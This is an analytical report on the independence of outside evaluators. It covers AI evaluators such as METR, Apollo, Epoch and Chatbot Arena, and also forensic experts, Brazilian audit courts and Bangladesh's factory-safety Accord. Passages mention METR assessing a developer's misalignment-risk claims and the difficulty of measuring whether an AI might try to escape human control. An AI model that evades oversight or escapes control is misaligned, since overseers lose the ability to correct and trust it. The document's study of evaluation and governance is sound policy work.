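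Apollo Research also sells a monitoring tool called Watcher, which AI developers could buy. As with Andersen's consulting for Enron, this raises the question of whether selling something else to the companies it evaluates could bias its findings. Research on auditors found only weak evidence that consulting fees in general led to bad audits, so Watcher alone is a poor reason to distrust Apollo's findings.

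AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has a similar policy to METR's. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When someone asked whether DeepMind had paid for an audit, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation.

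### Sharp criticism with the evidence removed

METR has published conclusions unfavorable to its hosts. For example, Jurkovic and colleagues examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company had not intended. They agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

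In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research could leave less time to notice dangerous abilities, and Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for this acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

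Part of the disagreement between Anthropic and METR concerned how close AI had come to doubling the pace of the company's work. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August claimed that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, the central estimate was just below a doubling, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public claim was literally consistent with that figure, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close it was to two. METR could correct the impression only because Anthropic had shown it the private version.

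An evaluator completely controlled by the developer hosting it would not have published any of this. Donors give METR an income that no developer can cut off, and METR's name helps Anthropic only if outsiders trust METR. DeAngelo made a similar argument about large audit firms.

The same November work also shows how much a developer can control without paying the evaluator. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, although in October it had announced only narrow categories for redaction. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

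That reason is believable, and METR could publish its main conclusions. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. A company's shareholders see less, because the auditor gives them its opinion but not its working papers.

But shareholders have some protection that METR's readers lack. Accountants work to common standards, and PCAOB inspectors can later open the working papers to check whether the opinion was justified. Nobody has that right over METR's assessment of Anthropic. If METR misread the evidence or interpreted it too generously, an outsider who sees only the redacted version would struggle to notice. In the test, redaction lowers *p* even when it doesn't change the conclusion.

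METR agreed with Anthropic each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, which is the conclusion that matters most to a company that wants to keep releasing models. Its record therefore doesn't show how a developer would treat an evaluator who wanted it to stop. A developer that tolerates criticism of its reasoning may be less tolerant of that. Developers less sure of a good result can also choose a more lenient evaluator, so METR's independence may be weak evidence that evaluators elsewhere are independent.

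### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research nonprofit Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. A test like this is useful only if models have not already seen the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with under 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

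Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until about the time of o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back, and had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

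Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10 percent, less than half OpenAI's own figure. The gap has innocent explanations. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its version compute for longer, and Epoch had changed the set of problems in the meantime. Epoch's decision to publish the lower score also suggests that OpenAI's funding had not made it obedient.

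The secrecy did more obvious harm than the payment. A reader who saw the 25 percent score in December had no reason to ask how much of the test OpenAI already had, or to give extra weight to the held-back problems. If Epoch had named its funder in November, mathematicians could also have decided whether they still wanted to contribute. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The largest is $22.7m, given in October 2026 by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

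### Twenty-seven tries at a leaderboard

In the second case, the developer controlled which results appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings and publishes a ranking, and developers advertise their places in it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

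A developer that submits many versions of a model to one rater and keeps the best score is shopping for ratings, and it gains more with each version it tries. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, even if every voter is honest. The site can reduce this error by discarding the private votes and rating the chosen version again. Some of the advantage is also real, since actual versions differ and the developer may have found a better one.

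The version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when the site rated it. The site's operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they expected, and they changed the rules to make their expectations clearer.

The leaderboard's operators rejected the wider criticism, arguing that a developer which submits more tests does not treat its rivals unfairly. Several of Singh's co-authors worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the same leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the outcome. But the operators' argument concerns fairness between developers and does not address inflated ratings. Even if every developer could submit 27 versions, the ratings would still be too high, and readers could correct for this only if the site published how many versions each developer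 had tested.

No one paid for a favourable result here. A rule requiring developers to register each test in advance and publish every score would have removed the advantage, regardless of who paid for the website.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The companies pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators.

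The accord had no dates until December, when the companies and a government task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

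The auditor will be in place a month before the standards are, and the company will write both the standards and the auditor's contract. The pledges remain voluntary, and no date is set for finishing an audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not specifying who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai is right that the accord leaves these points open, though her company, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it.

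The securities acts of the 1930s had the same gap, but Congress had created the SEC, which could fill it later. Jay Clayton, who chairs the AI task force, ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. A voluntary accord gives him no power comparable to the SEC's power to reject an auditor.

The embedded assessors may already satisfy the pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as part of how it meets the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If he is right, a developer could count as having hired an auditor whether it arranges a six-week review of selected tests or gives a permanent team wide access.

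### Licensing the verifiers

Lawmakers have mostly focused on who should be allowed to evaluate frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed verifiers, and Connecticut has chosen a pilot. California's SB 813, written by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have a state agency certify "independent verification organisations" to test frontier models.

Accounts of what happened to SB 813 conflict. According to Stan, the legislature passed it, with the last vote on 30 August 2026, and it gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to certify the organisations. It is less clear what the governor did with the bill, so it is safer to treat SB 813 as a bill that the legislature approved than as a law in force.

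Licensing can keep out incompetent verifiers and lets the state revoke the licence of one that lies, which raises *L*. But it does not change *d* if developers can still choose among the licensed firms. The SEC had recognised all three large rating agencies when they gave AAA ratings to bad mortgage securities.

Licensing verifiers can give developers more reason to shop for a lenient one if the verifier's approval has legal value. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Rules that favoured AAA bonds similarly gave issuers more reason to shop for ratings.

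### Four proposed remedies

Other proposals cover in more detail how evaluators get work and who pays them. They rest on different views of where the main danger lies, and each leaves the developer with at least one of its powers.

AVERI leads the work on independence rules and sets a strict example by refusing cash from developers. METR and AVERI can turn money down because donors support them, but donors may not want to fund regular audits of every large developer for decades. Brundage has therefore suggested that developers pay into a common fund. If the six signatories of the accord had shared METR's $71m equally, each would have paid about $12m, an amount they could easily afford and less than half of what Enron paid for its audit in 2000.

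With a pool, an evaluator's income would no longer come directly from the developer it evaluates. But in Pensamiento and Valdés's experiment, being paid by the audited party made little difference when that party didn't choose the auditor, and most of these evaluators already take no fee. The pool would mainly help by funding more evaluators. If developers still decided which evaluators to admit, they could deny access to a strict one while paying their full share of its budget.

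A second approach is to publish the conditions of each evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has issued a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI. Apollo's right to explain its own limits serves the same purpose. Developers can accept such a standard quickly because it requires them to give up little, and readers who know what an evaluator could not see can discount its conclusions accordingly.

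The weakness of disclosure is that readers must know how much to discount the findings. An investor who knows how many agencies an issuer consulted can at least estimate how inflated the best rating is, but nobody can make a similar estimate for an assessment that left out all the models a developer uses only internally. Disclosure also gives evaluators no power to refuse bad terms if the developer can find another evaluator who will accept them.

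The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to developers. Of the four proposals, only this one directly changes who selects the auditor, and the evidence from Gujarat, South Korea and laboratory experiments favours it over the others. The clearinghouse resembles the board that the Franken-Wicker amendment would have created for rating agencies.

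Developers have a stronger objection to assignment than Korean companies did. An accountant sees sales figures and contracts, but an AI auditor might need a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who stole them could run a copy. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The clearinghouse would therefore have to judge security as well as skill, and few organisations would pass at first, though METR already works inside two of the six companies.

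Secure enclaves, which Carly Tryens recommends on AVERI's website, could reduce this risk. These protected computing environments can let an auditor run agreed tests without copying the underlying material, which makes it easier for a developer to accept an auditor it doesn't want. But someone must still decide which tests the enclave will permit, and a developer with the final say would regain much of the control it lost when the auditor was assigned.

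The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has proposed mandatory insurance. In principle, this gives control of the audit to an insurer, which wants it to be accurate because the insurer must pay if the audit misses a problem that causes an accident. The insurer can also charge careless developers more.

This works less well for very large disasters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100bn of harm, and that the insurer's policy pays out at most $1bn. The expected harm is $100m a year, but the insurer's expected payout is $1m. The insurer would lose money by spending $20m a year on audits, even if the audits removed the danger entirely. Developers who can choose their insurer may also avoid one that demands a strict auditor, unless its lower losses let it charge less.

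Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers also seldom make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. This is a problem for all these schemes, because even an assigned, well-funded evaluator would still have to rely heavily on judgement. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that others can test that judgement.

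If she is right, redaction does more harm here than it would in accounting, where an outsider can at least ask whether the auditor followed the standard. An evaluator's honest mistakes would also be harder to tell from favours. Developers are now helping to write the rules. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them and what access they should have.

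## Experts whose findings follow their side: courts, arbitration and party politics

If an AI developer can pick its own evaluator, its critics might reasonably ask to appoint one too. In many criminal courts, the prosecution and the defence each hire an expert, and a judge or jury hears both. An expert who expects more work from one side still has reason to please it, but that side is no longer always the party under examination. The defence's expert, like an auditor hired by the company it audits, has a motive to report falsely that nothing is wrong, while the prosecution's expert has a motive to raise a false alarm.

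### The same files, scored for opposite sides

Some American states can keep sex offenders locked up after their sentences end if they seem likely to offend again. Experts in these cases often use the PCL-R, which measures psychopathic traits on a scale up to 40. The scorer has to judge, for example, whether someone is glib or superficially charming. Another instrument, the Static-99R, relies more on recorded facts and less on judgement.

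In 23 Texas trials, prosecution experts scored offenders about one standard deviation higher on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) than defence experts did, according to *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024). But the lawyers may have hired experts who already leaned their way. To rule this out, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues randomly assigned each expert to a side in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

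Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the experiment. The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in both instruments in return for a day of scoring, and 108 came back a few weeks later to do it for $400. A retired lawyer briefed them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same real case files, and only four guessed that it was an experiment.

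In the three main cases, the prosecution's experts scored offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than the defence's experts did. Short puts this gap at 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations, and the gap on the Static-99R, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement, at 0.14 to 0.42.

The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29 percent of pairs, the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap in under 3 percent. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because it assumes the small errors typical of research settings, and these experts disagreed widely even with others on their own side. A three-point gap equal to 0.7 standard deviations implies a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If scores are normally distributed, about 16 percent of pairs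 would then differ by more than six points in that direction even if the side had no influence. On this estimate, taking sides nearly doubled the number of large gaps, which is serious but much less than the tenfold increase Boccaccini's comparison implies.

The experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show which side's scores were less accurate. It also doesn't separate the effect of loyalty from that of money. The lawyer hinted at future work if the day went well, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a repost of a forensic psychologist's blog.

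Most of the experts seem to have been unaware of any bias of their own. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to bias, public-sector experts named private practitioners, and newcomers named their more experienced colleagues. This fits Max Bazerman's argument about unconscious bias better than the false readings in Gujarat did.

### Sympathisers and appointees

The gap is twice as wide in real cases as in the experiment. Prosecution experts gave an average PCL-R score of about 24, and defence experts gave the same people about 18, according to Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges*. Some of the increase probably comes from lawyers choosing sympathetic experts, but real experts also spend much longer with the lawyers and may interview the offender themselves.

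Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court in death penalty cases. About two-thirds would work for any of the three. Another 9 percent would work for the defence alone or for the defence and the court, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. A side that appoints its own expert therefore chooses from people who have already decided they are willing to work for it.

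In international arbitration, where companies take disputes to private judges, each side commonly appoints one member of a panel of three. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, ran survey experiments with arbitration professionals around the world and found that they tended to favour the party that had appointed them. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Blind appointments and international arbitrators* (2016), the researchers gave arbitrators a short description of a case and told some, at random, that one party had appointed them. The others had a blind appointment, meaning they did not know which party had chosen them. Because this was a survey, the arbitrators had no actual client to please.

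Blind appointment should remove this kind of loyalty, but a party could still nominate someone whose views it already liked. It is also hard to keep experts from knowing which side appointed them when the investigation requires them to work with that side.

Telling experts to be impartial may not help much. In a small experiment with 38 participants, Short found that information about an expert witness's duties did not reduce the bias. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tried a more demanding remedy in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an allegation of child abuse on behalf of the alleged victim's lawyer, the defence or the court. About half used a structured method from intelligence analysis, in which they tested each piece of evidence against several explanations.

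The method made no significant difference, so the table combines both groups. The evidence score runs from −1, if all the evidence a participant found most important favoured the defence, to +1, if it all favoured the accuser.

| Participant worked for | Credibility of the allegation (0–100) | Evidence score | Difficulty of the case (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged victim's lawyer | 27 | −0.69 | 42 |
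| Court | 28 | −0.75 | 48 |
| Defence | 20 | −0.88 | 35 |

The difference in evidence scores between the two opposing sides was only just statistically significant, and the differences in credibility were not significant. Participants working for the defence also found the case significantly easier than those working for the court, perhaps because the defence's letter had presented only one side of it. The figures suggest that an appointee can reach much the same overall verdict as a neutral expert but give the judge a more one-sided account of the reasons. Earlier studies had mixed results, and one team could not reproduce the bias with another team's materials, so expert bias of this kind is common but not inevitable.

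### When rival parties bring out the truth

Economists have a more favourable view of interested witnesses. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985, an early version of a 1986 article) shows that a decision-maker can sometimes learn everything from a single biased source. Suppose a seller has a test certificate that scores a machine from 1 to 10, and can hide it from the buyer but cannot forge it. A seller with a 10 will show it. The buyer then knows that anyone who hides a certificate has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 will show it too. The same reasoning continues down the scale until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain from showing the certificate.

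This works only if the buyer knows that the certificate exists, understands what the seller wants and treats silence as bad news. A second party with opposite interests can protect a less suspicious buyer. If a rival seller has a copy of the certificate, the rival will show it whenever the score is low. The buyer then doesn't need to infer anything from silence, because every fact that matters helps one of the two sellers, and that seller will reveal it.

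This works only if the court can check the evidence. A PCL-R score is partly an opinion, and a court that hears 28 from one expert and 22 from another has no correct score to compare them with. Opposing experts are more useful when they point to items in the file that the other side left out, which would correct the selective use of evidence that Otzipka and Volbert found.

Both sides also need access to the same evidence. A critic's expert who can test only a released model cannot contradict a developer's expert who has seen the internal records.

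The two sides must also want opposite things. Borrowers and insurers, for example, have no reason to expose an inflated private rating that suits both. Two political parties could similarly agree to leave out a fact that embarrasses both.

### Why two advocates may search harder

The discussion so far has assumed that the evidence already exists and someone only has to disclose it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider how to get people to look for evidence. They argue that two advocates can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator when pay can depend only on the final decision.

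Suppose a government is deciding whether to raise a safety limit, lower it or leave it alone. Looking for evidence for each change costs an investigator $10,000 and has a 40 percent chance of success. If evidence turns up for both changes, or for neither, the limit stays where it is. The government cannot see how hard anyone worked, so it pays a bonus only if the limit changes.

A neutral investigator who looks for evidence on only one side has a 40 percent chance of earning the bonus. Looking on both sides raises the chance only to 48 percent (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because a second discovery may cancel the first. The second search costs $10,000 and adds 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $125,000 to make that search worthwhile. With that bonus, the government pays an average of $60,000 for $20,000 of work.

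Suppose the government hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only if the limit moves that advocate's way. Each has a 24 percent chance of earning the bonus, so about $41,700 covers the cost of the search. The government pays $20,000 on average for the same two searches. If each search had a 50 percent chance of success, no bonus of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to do both, because the second would not improve the chance of being paid.

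Advocates lose this advantage if the government can pay for evidence directly. A payment of $25,000 for each verified discovery would give one investigator enough reason to look for evidence on both sides, and would again cost $20,000 on average. Gujarat's accuracy pay was closer to this, since it did not favour any particular finding. Advocates are more useful where nobody can assess the work afterwards.

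Murrie and colleagues could not have observed this benefit, because they gave every expert the same files and nobody had to search. Their experiment measures how partisanship affects judgement, but not whether a partisan would have found a document that a neutral expert missed.

### Credit analysts and the president's party

Political loyalty can also affect findings when no party has appointed or paid the examiner. In *Partisan Professionals* (2019; final version 2021), Kempf and Tsoutsoura matched credit analysts at Moody's, S&P and Fitch with voter registration records from Illinois, New Jersey and New York City. Their sample covers 557 analysts and ratings of 1,984 American companies from 2000 to early 2018.

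They compared analysts of different political affiliations who covered the same company in the same quarter, so changes in the company's finances cannot explain the result. Analysts who did not belong to the president's party lowered their ratings by 0.013 notches more per quarter than those who did. That is about 11 percent of the average quarterly adjustment, and it adds up to 0.21 notches over a four-year presidency. The effect is fairly small compared with the 0.56 notches an issuer gained by picking the better of two honest ratings in the earlier example of ratings shopping. But investors don't seem to correct for it, and Kempf and Tsoutsoura estimate that replacing an analyst from the president's party with one outside it changes a company's market value by $89m to $107m over a presidential term.

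The analysts probably believed their ratings. In a survey, Democratic and Republican analysts assessed the economy very differently. The partisan gap in ratings was larger when the general public was more divided about the economy, and the president's party made no difference to ratings of companies whose business depends little on the economic cycle. An analyst who wanted only to help a party would have had less reason to make an exception for those companies.

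The study shows that analysts disagreed along party lines, but not which of them were right. Those who supported the president may have been too optimistic, or their colleagues too pessimistic. The direction of the difference also depended on which party held the White House, so an agency could not correct for it with a fixed adjustment to the ratings of analysts from one party. Pairing analysts from both parties would at least reveal the disagreement.

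### Brazil's audit courts

In Brazil, politicians appoint most of the people who judge other politicians' accounts. Each state has an audit court that examines the yearly accounts of its municipalities and can recommend rejecting them. A mayor whose accounts are rejected may be barred from elected office for eight years.

According to *Can Politicians Police Themselves?* (Hidalgo, Canello and Lima-de-Oliveira, 2016), the state legislature names four of the seven councillors on each of these courts and the governor names one, with few restrictions. The governor also appoints a career auditor and a public prosecutor, choosing each from a list of three that the court supplies. When a seat is empty, a professional auditor hired through open competition fills in.

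A lottery assigns each municipality's accounts to one councillor, who receives the evidence from the court's permanent staff and recommends a verdict to the other councillors. Councillors therefore cannot pick friendly or hostile cases, and the evidence should be equally good for all of them. This lets Hidalgo and colleagues compare how different kinds of appointee treat similar mayors.

Councillors whom politicians had appointed freely were less willing to punish municipalities than career officials were. The average difference was modest, but these councillors were substantially more lenient towards mayors from the party that had appointed them. Career officials whom the governor had picked from the lists of three were also more lenient than the substitutes, whom no politician had chosen, which suggests that even a choice between three qualified candidates helped the governor's side.

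Councillors keep their seats until a mandatory retirement age, and politicians cannot remove them, so *d* in the test used for auditors is close to zero. Yet the favouritism remains. Some of it probably comes from who is appointed, since a separate report by Transparency Brazil found that 60 percent of councillors had held elected office before joining a court. Gratitude or party loyalty could explain the rest. The lottery assigned cases, not jobs, so appointees and substitutes may also differ in other ways, such as experience.

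Brazil has not really tried appointment by rivals. Candidates need a majority in the legislature, which governors' coalitions usually control, so opposition parties rarely get a candidate appointed. An opposition member might reduce the protection mayors get from their own party, but only if the rules guaranteed the opposition a place. In Bangladesh and Italy, boards shared by rival interests come closer to this.

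### Deciding between two reports

When each side has its own expert, someone still has to decide between them, and judges may not be sceptical enough. Short describes a survey in which 75 Canadian judges read part of a court transcript that included an expert's risk assessment, and 77 percent accepted the expert's opinion without disagreement. Each judge read only one report, so the survey doesn't show what they would have done with two that conflicted.

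When the finding is a number, the judge can average the two experts' figures. If one expert scores 1.5 points too high and the other 1.5 too low, the biases cancel out. If the prosecution's expert scores three points too high and the defence's is unbiased, the average is still 1.5 points too high. Averaging also reduces random error, by about 30 percent if the two experts' errors are independent. Two neutral experts would give the same benefit, so this is a reason to hear a second expert, but not a reason for that expert to be partisan.

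Yes-or-no findings are harder to combine. Suppose, as an invented example, that one case in ten has a real fault. The accuser's expert reports a fault in 90 percent of cases that have one and 40 percent of those that don't. The defender's expert reports a fault in 50 percent of cases that have one and 5 percent of those that don't. The calculation assumes that the experts make their errors independently.

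| What the experts report | How often this happens | Chance of a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a fault | 6% | 71% |
| Only the accuser's expert does | 39% | 12% |
| Only the defender's expert does | 3% | 16% |
| Neither does | 52% | 1% |

The judge learns most when an expert reports something unwelcome to the side that appointed them. When both experts report a fault, the chance that it is real is 71 percent. But in 39 percent of cases each expert says what their own side wants to hear, and the chance of a fault is then 12 percent, barely more than the 10 percent the judge started with. To learn more, the judge must examine the evidence or ask someone else to do so.

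Some Australian courts question the opposing experts together, so that each can challenge the other in front of the judge. This may help if they disagree about something the judge can check, such as whether a document is missing. If they differ only in judgement, a third expert may have to decide, and both sides will want to influence the choice of that expert.

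## Inspectors and auditors answerable to rival interests: Bangladesh and Italy

Rival interests can share control of a single inspector instead of each hiring their own expert, as clothing brands and trade unions have done in Bangladesh since 2013. Italian law applies a related idea by giving minority shareholders in listed companies a seat on a board that oversees the accounts.

### Rana Plaza and the Accord

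On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories. The bank and shops on the lower floors stayed closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in, and the building collapsed. James, Miles and colleagues (2018) report that 1,129 people died and 2,515 were injured.

Donaghey and Reinecke (2017) report in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* that auditors had checked two of the Rana Plaza factories shortly before the collapse, using the standard of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a retailers' scheme. Social auditors often lacked specialised expertise, so even an impartial one might have missed a structural fault. Factories that pay for their own audits get slightly milder reports, but nobody has shown that payment explains the failure at Rana Plaza.

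The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh followed in May 2013. Two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, signed it with several Bangladeshi unions and, eventually, more than 200 brands. Brands and unions each had three seats on the steering committee, factory owners had none, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair.

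The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory. The committee could interfere with the inspector's work only on clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year into a common fund, depending on how much it bought from Bangladesh. The Accord published its inspection reports and each factory's repair plan.

A factory that refused to make repairs received warnings, and if it still refused, every signatory brand had to stop buying from it. In return, brands promised to keep up their orders from Bangladesh for two years, so that owners could afford to invest. If a brand broke its promises, unions could take it to binding arbitration and enforce the result in the courts of the brand's home country.

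A factory could neither choose nor dismiss the inspector, so it had almost no influence over *d* in the comparison of *d* × *V* with *p* × *L*. The brands had some reason to want mild reports, because closing a factory delays their orders, but they had only half the votes and could not replace a strict inspector without the unions' agreement.

The unions also had mixed interests, because workers lose their wages when a factory closes. Of eight factories that had closed permanently, only one had paid its workers full compensation by the time Donaghey and Reinecke finished their study. The unions' claim to speak for the workforce was weak, since only 65 of about 1,500 Accord factories had a registered union at the time of the disaster.

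### The Alliance

Several American companies objected to the Accord because it was legally binding. Led by Gap and Walmart, they launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. Its 29 member brands, all but one of them North American, paid up to $1m a year each, and these fees were the only legally binding part of the arrangement.

Brand representatives held four seats on the Alliance's board, more than any other group. Three outside experts and a chair from outside the industry held the other permanent seats. Factory owners also had a voice at first, because the head of their trade body, the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), sat on the board until July 2015. Unions could join only an advisory committee.

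The Accord and the Alliance agreed on common inspection standards and a common report format, so their early findings are roughly comparable. The next table uses Donaghey and Reinecke's figures, with percentages calculated from them.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories covered, October 2016 | 1,646 | 770 |
| Initial inspections | 1,454 | 662 |
| Sent to a government panel as a possible threat to life | 34 (2.3% of inspections) | 26 (3.9%) |
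| Closed | 16 (1.1% of inspections) | 8 (1.2%) |
| Cut off from member brands by September 2016 | 41 (2.5% of factories covered) | 97 (12.6%) |

The Alliance reported a slightly higher share of dangerous factories than the Accord and cut off a much higher share. We would expect the opposite if brands used their control to protect suppliers. But the Alliance may have had worse factories, and its brands could drop a supplier more easily because they had not promised to keep up their orders. A high rate of cut-offs may mean that inspectors are strict, or that brands find it cheaper to leave than to help pay for repairs.

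The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report* says that 93 percent of all repairs and 90 percent of those most critical to safety were complete, and that 428 factories had finished all the material items in their original plans. By then the Alliance had cut off 178 factories for making too little progress, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018).

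A programme can raise its completion rate without any more repairs by cutting off slow factories. Suppose 100 factories have ten faults each, and 80 of them fix everything while the other 20 fix half. The completion rate is 90 percent. If the programme drops those 20 factories from the count, the rate rises to 100 percent, although 100 faults remain. The Alliance's 93 percent refers to its affiliated factories, so it may leave out some of the worst ones.

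The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reported that the Accord's repairs were nearly complete at more than 400 factories after four years. Anner (2018) found in *Binding Power* that the number of Accord factories in multi-purpose buildings like Rana Plaza fell from 155 in 2014 to 79 in 2018. These measures are too different from the Alliance's to show which programme repaired more.

Both bodies published inspection reports online. Ordinary social auditors did not, because their reports belonged to the client. Critics quoted in International Business Times' *Bangladesh Garment Factories* still complained that one of the Alliance's progress reports gave too few specifics.

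The Alliance was better than the Accord at hearing from individual workers. Its telephone helpline took 98,580 calls between July 2014 and October 2016, and about a fifth of the issues raised concerned safety, including locked exits and cracked columns. The Accord had received only 67 formal complaints by October 2016, 24 of them from unions. Its complaint procedure was slow and hard for workers without a union to use, but the Accord could order a factory to reinstate a worker dismissed for complaining.

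### Why the comparison is unfair to both

The Alliance's record does not show what brands would have done without the Accord. About half of the Alliance's factories also supplied Accord brands, and each programme accepted the other's inspections there. An owner who made repairs for the Alliance might also have feared losing Accord customers.

Donaghey and Reinecke argue that competition between the two programmes also raised the Alliance's standards. Students in the United States protested that the Alliance gave workers no voice, and its brands had to match some of what the Accord offered to look credible. Nine months after the launch, the labour committee persuaded the Alliance to add a rule against reprisals. This rule protected only workers facing imminent and serious danger, while the Accord's protected anyone who believed the building was unsafe.

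Donaghey and Reinecke's best evidence that the programmes worked was that no major industrial accident had occurred in a Bangladeshi garment factory since Rana Plaza. That record ended in July 2017, when a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory and killed 11 people. The Accord's inspections may well have prevented other collapses and fires, but they had not covered boilers.

### Giving the factory owners a third of the votes

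Factory owners objected to having no say in a programme that could make them lose most of their customers. The Accord offered the BGMEA two formal meetings a year with the steering committee, but no seat on it. Under the original rules, if a factory repeatedly failed to make repairs, brands had to stop buying from it and from every other factory with the same owner.

Some owners who had lost their customers went to court, and in 2018 the government threatened to shut down the Accord's operations. In May 2019 the Accord and the BGMEA reached a settlement, which an appeal court accepted. Just Style reported that the settlement gave the Accord's Bangladesh office 281 working days before a new body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, took over its work and staff.

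The council began work in June 2020. Its board has 18 members, six each from the owners, the brands and the unions, with an ILO official as neutral convener, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Governance*. The unions' share of the votes therefore fell to a third from half on the old committee, where neither side could outvote the other. The owners and brands together hold the other two-thirds.

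Supporters thought the inspections could survive the change. IndustriALL's *Accord transition agreement signed in Bangladesh* said the agreement guaranteed the Accord's principles and policies. In a statement published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre in November 2020, the BGMEA praised the council for giving all the main parties an equal voice. The council's founding articles, published by the International Accord (2023), require it to keep a public database of inspection reports and repairs.

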